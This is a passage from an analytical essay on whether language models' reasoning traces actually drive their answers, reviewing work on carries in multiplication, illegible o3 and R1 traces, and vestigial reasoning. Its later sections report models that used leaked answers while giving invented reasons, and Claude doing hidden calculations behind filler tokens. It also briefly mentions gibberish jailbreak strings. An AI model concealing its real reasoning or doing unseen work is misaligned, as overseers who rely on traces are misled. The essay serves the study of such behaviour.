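Other studies of pretrained models are more favourable to Kambhampati's view. Kambhampati and colleagues cite their group's work, in which Llama and Qwen models answered questions better after training on incorrect traces than on correct ones. They also cite another group's study, in which smaller models improved at mathematics and programming after training on traces full of wrong calculations. These results show that a model can learn something useful from a bad trace, just as Gandhi and colleagues' Llama learned checking and backtracking from examples with wrong solutions.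 They are weaker evidence about how a model uses its trace when it answers, because a model that can already add doesn't have to copy the wrong sums in its training examples.

### Mumbling to jog the memory

Kambhampati and colleagues argue in a position paper that traces resemble human scratch work because models learn from human text. Outcome rewards don't make the words meaningful, and many of the traces that researchers could check formally were invalid. Any meaning that people find in the text may therefore be accidental, though readers assume that a familiar "hmm" or "aha" means what it would mean coming from a person.

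One of their main worries is misplaced trust. In an experiment by members of the group, people who couldn't check a model's answers trusted them more after seeing a trace or a summary of one, whether the answers were right or wrong. In another, training smaller models on R1's long traces worked best, but people rated those traces the least interpretable. These results are good reasons not to treat a plausible trace as proof that an answer is correct, but they aren't evidence about whether the trace helped produce the answer.

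One token can change the direction of the rest of a trace, whether or not it expresses an insight. Macar and colleagues changed a model's plan in most cases by inserting a sentence of doubt. This weakens the paper's further argument that "aha" can't mark a sudden insight because the next forward pass differs from the last only by that one token.

The paper tentatively suggests that traces help because training finds whatever extra text makes a correct answer more probable. If so, the text doesn't have to make sense to people. Kambhampati and colleagues point to gibberish strings that get models to ignore their safety training.

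This proposal is too broad because it fits every useful trace. Writing 340 and 68 before adding them also makes 408 more likely. The proposal rivals the functional claim only if the text is supposed to help in some way other than holding results, splitting the problem or trying solutions.

In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Kambhampati calls language models' reasoning "approximate retrieval". He compares it to mumbling words to yourself to jog your memory, when it hardly matters what the words are. He also doubts that a model would describe its reasoning step by step before giving a solution, because he thinks this is much harder for it than guessing the solution.

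He has this backwards, at least for long multiplication, because Zhu and colleagues' model could multiply larger numbers only by writing out the steps. When they overwrote a carry, the model produced exactly the product that the new carry implied, which is even harder to explain as memory-jogging. If the words only helped the model retrieve an answer, the changed carry might have confused it, but there would be no reason for it to produce that particular product.

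Quanta Magazine also quotes Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, who blames Apple's results on a training quirk in now-obsolete models and says that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have this problem. The article gives no test that would confirm this. But all the researchers interviewed for it acknowledged that negative findings, especially those about small open models, may not apply to the latest systems.

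According to the same article, a study from Northeastern University and Berkeley found that 30% to 60% of the steps in the traces of open reasoning models had little effect on the answers. Removing half the steps barely reduced performance. This is consistent with R1's repeated checks of the same result. A large share of a trace can therefore contribute little to the answer while the rest contains the calculation.

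### Carrying the one

A model can also describe a valid method that it didn't use. In Claude 3.5 Haiku's calculation of 36 + 59, Lindsey and colleagues found two paths running in parallel. One estimates the sum, and the other works out the last digit from 6 and 9. If the estimate puts the sum between 88 and 97, the answer must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5.

When asked how it got 95, the model described carrying, which is a valid method but not the one the network used. This may be because the model learned to explain addition from text in which people explain it, but learned to add by being trained to predict the right digits, using whatever method worked.

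The example is less relevant to longer calculations than it seems, because Claude needed only one forward pass for the sum and had no use for written steps. In a trace for 8493 × 7, a network may compute each digit by an equally unfamiliar method and still use the written carry in the next step. The trace is then accurate about the intermediate results and their order, but not about how the network computed each one.

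### Tracking swaps in groups

MIT's *The unique, mathematical shortcuts language models use to predict dynamic scenarios* (2025) describes how Belinda Li, Zifan Guo and Jacob Andreas studied a similar difference with a version of the five-cups problem. They gave models a starting order of digits, such as 42135, and a list of moves, and had them predict the final order. The models did not follow the digits move by move. One common method was to combine neighbouring moves into groups and then combine the groups, as the theory of limited depth suggests.

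For example, the four swaps that earlier turned ABCDE into AEDCB can be combined in pairs. The first two swaps put the items from positions 2, 5, 3, 4 and 1 in that order, and the last two put the items from positions 5, 2, 4, 3 and 1 in that order. Applying the second rule to the result of the first gives the items from the original positions 1, 5, 4, 3 and 2, which is AEDCB. This calculation never produces BEDCA, the order after three swaps.

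Some models used a second method, which first works out whether the final arrangement is even or odd. Each swap changes even to odd or odd to even, so four swaps must produce an even arrangement. This rules out half of the 120 possible orders before the grouping begins. Models using this method learned more slowly and did worse on long lists, which Li attributes to relying too much on the shortcut.

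The researchers identified the methods by probing the models and by replacing some activations to see how the predictions changed. The models were small and fine-tuned on artificial data, although size made little difference to the results.

If one of these models listed the order after every swap, the list would be a valid solution but a poor description of the model's usual method. However, writing the list could change the method, as writing a trace seems to have done for Gemma in Dai and Fan's swap experiment. The way a network solves a problem without writing is therefore weak evidence of how it solves the same problem with a trace.

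### Traces that nobody can read

People could read the text in all these cases. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) collects examples from OpenAI's o3 that are much harder to follow. The model calls possible readers of its trace "watchers", which is odd but understandable. Elsewhere it repeats words such as "disclaim", "vantage" and "illusions" ten times or more. On a set of science puzzles, it used "marinade" 8,344 times as often as people do in ordinary text.

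1a3orn lists six explanations and what each one predicts. The table shows four of them.

| Explanation | Effect of removing the odd text | Another sign to look for |
|---|---|---|
| The model has developed a more efficient language | Large loss of accuracy | Word frequencies follow the pattern found in human languages |
| The odd text is a habit that happened to accompany success | Little or no loss | The odd words have little influence on other tokens |
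| The odd text helps the model break out of repetition | Some loss | The odd text comes in long stretches |
| The language has drifted at random | No clear prediction | Training the model to write normally costs nothing |

Another explanation is that the model is hiding its reasoning. If so, we would expect more odd text in tests of honesty or obedience, which people are likely to monitor, but "marinade" was slightly less common there than in the science puzzles. The sixth explanation is that two learned habits conflict on an unusual question.

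Random drift can't be the full explanation for every model, since R1 did slightly worse when DeepSeek rewarded it for keeping to one language. 1a3orn also points out that several causes may act together, for example when a meaningless habit later becomes useful.

Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, tested whether models need the unreadable parts of their reasoning traces. He gave 14 models difficult science questions and had another model grade how readable their traces were. R1, R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often lapsed into random words and foreign characters, then answered in clear language. The Claude models' traces were much more readable.

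In the removal test, Jose cut QwQ's traces at the point where they became unreadable and made the model answer from what was left. It gave 36% more wrong answers. Something after the cut was therefore useful, but it may not have been the unreadable text, because the cut also removed any readable text that came later. Cutting readable traces at similar points would be a fairer comparison. When Jose sampled 100 answers to each question, readability had almost no correlation with correctness (r = 0.06), so there was no sign that the unreadable text worked better than ordinary language.

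An even more basic problem is that the R1 results changed with the company hosting the model. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist reran Jose's code using a different host. The average unreadability score fell from 4.3 to 2.3, and no trace scored above 5. R1's error rate also fell, from 40.3% to 28.8% overall and from 78% to 48% on the questions with the least readable traces in Jose's run.

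Much of R1's gibberish therefore seems to have come from a badly configured server rather than from its training. Jose accepted that faulty set-ups had contaminated his results and that some of his claims lacked good evidence. He thinks the results for QwQ may be less affected but isn't confident. Faulty set-ups don't explain o3's strange vocabulary, which nostalgebraist describes as quite different from the random words in the R1 traces. It is unclear whether o3 uses its strange words to solve problems, since neither experiment removed them from its traces.

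### Reasoning left over from training

Readable text can also be a leftover habit, because reinforcement learning reinforces even the parts of a successful attempt that contributed nothing. In *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, Caleb Biddulph calls this vestigial reasoning, after organs that have lost their function.

His main example is a model trained to judge loan applications under a hidden rule, such as approving only Canadian applicants. The model learned to follow the rule but wrote about other things in its traces. Andy Arditi, who had studied this setup with colleagues, made the trained model answer without a trace. Its decisions matched the rule 99.5% of the time with a trace and 73.6% without one. When the instructions no longer asked for an analysis, its decisions without a trace matched the rule 81.3% of the time.

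The model could make most of its decisions without writing anything, but its error rate rose from 0.5% to almost 19% even in the better case. Biddulph attributes the increase to the unfamiliar format. That may be right, but the trace may also have helped the model decide.

Training can remove the real reason for a decision from a trace, even if the model doesn't plan to conceal it. Suppose another hidden rule rewards the model for approving applicants with a negative net income. Early in training, when the model mentions income, it will usually argue for rejecting these applicants, which is sensible but wrong under this rule. Attempts that leave out income or play it down get more reward, so training makes them more common.

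A commenter on Biddulph's post objected that a penalty for long traces would probably remove most of the useless text, and he agreed. The loan task is also very easy. The model only has to notice one fact about the applicant, so writing irrelevant text doesn't lower its reward. On a problem that the network can't solve in one pass, attempts with irrelevant steps would usually fail and earn no reward.

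### Hints the trace doesn't mention

In hint experiments, researchers put a clue to the answer in the prompt and check whether it appears in the trace. Biddulph cites research by Anthropic in which the expected answer to a multiple-choice question had leaked into the prompt. The model used the leaked answer and made up other reasons for it. Training with an outcome reward made it mention the leak slightly more often, but this soon levelled off. Biddulph attributes this to mentioning the clue earning no extra reward once a model can use it in a single pass.

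A model can also do hidden work while it writes meaningless text. Baherwani and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 a main task and a hidden constraint in modular arithmetic. With filler tokens, the model could satisfy the constraint without becoming less accurate on the main task. Its output showed no sign of the second calculation.

Barez and colleagues conclude that a trace is neither necessary nor sufficient for a trustworthy interpretation of a model, and these experiments support that conclusion. A trace that doesn't mention the leaked answer gives a false impression of why the model chose that answer, and a person who relies on the trace to find such influences will miss some of them.

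But a model can leave an influence out of its trace and still do the calculation there. If the answer has been leaked, the model can copy it without working anything out. Without a leaked answer, a model that has to multiply two long numbers still needs the partial products and carries. The model may not mention that it recognised the problem or prefers a particular method, but the next digit can still depend on the written carry. Hint experiments mostly test whether a trace includes everything that affected the answer. They would count against the functional claim only if models also got the right answer on problems as hard as this multiplication without using what they had written.

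### The version of the claim that survives

The strongest version of the functional claim is that a trace helps because it describes how the network solves the problem. Haiku's account of 36 + 59 and the loan model's traces contradict this. The swapped mazes also rule out the claim that every useful trace works through reasoning about the problem.

A narrower version of the claim is still plausible. If a problem needs more dependent steps than a network can carry out in one pass, and there is no room to work them out in the answer itself, the model can continue from results and choices written in its trace. Other text in the trace may contribute nothing, and the network may carry out each step in a way the words don't describe. The experiment in which Zhu and colleagues changed the carries directly supports this version, at least for a model trained on that procedure.

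Whether a problem is hard enough depends on the model. A larger model may be able to do a calculation in a single pass that a smaller one can do only in writing, so it wouldn't need the written steps. Evidence against the narrower claim would have to come from problems that the model can't solve without a trace. The claim would be false for a model that solved these problems just as well with traces from unrelated problems, or that gave the same answers after every intermediate result was changed, without recomputing those results.
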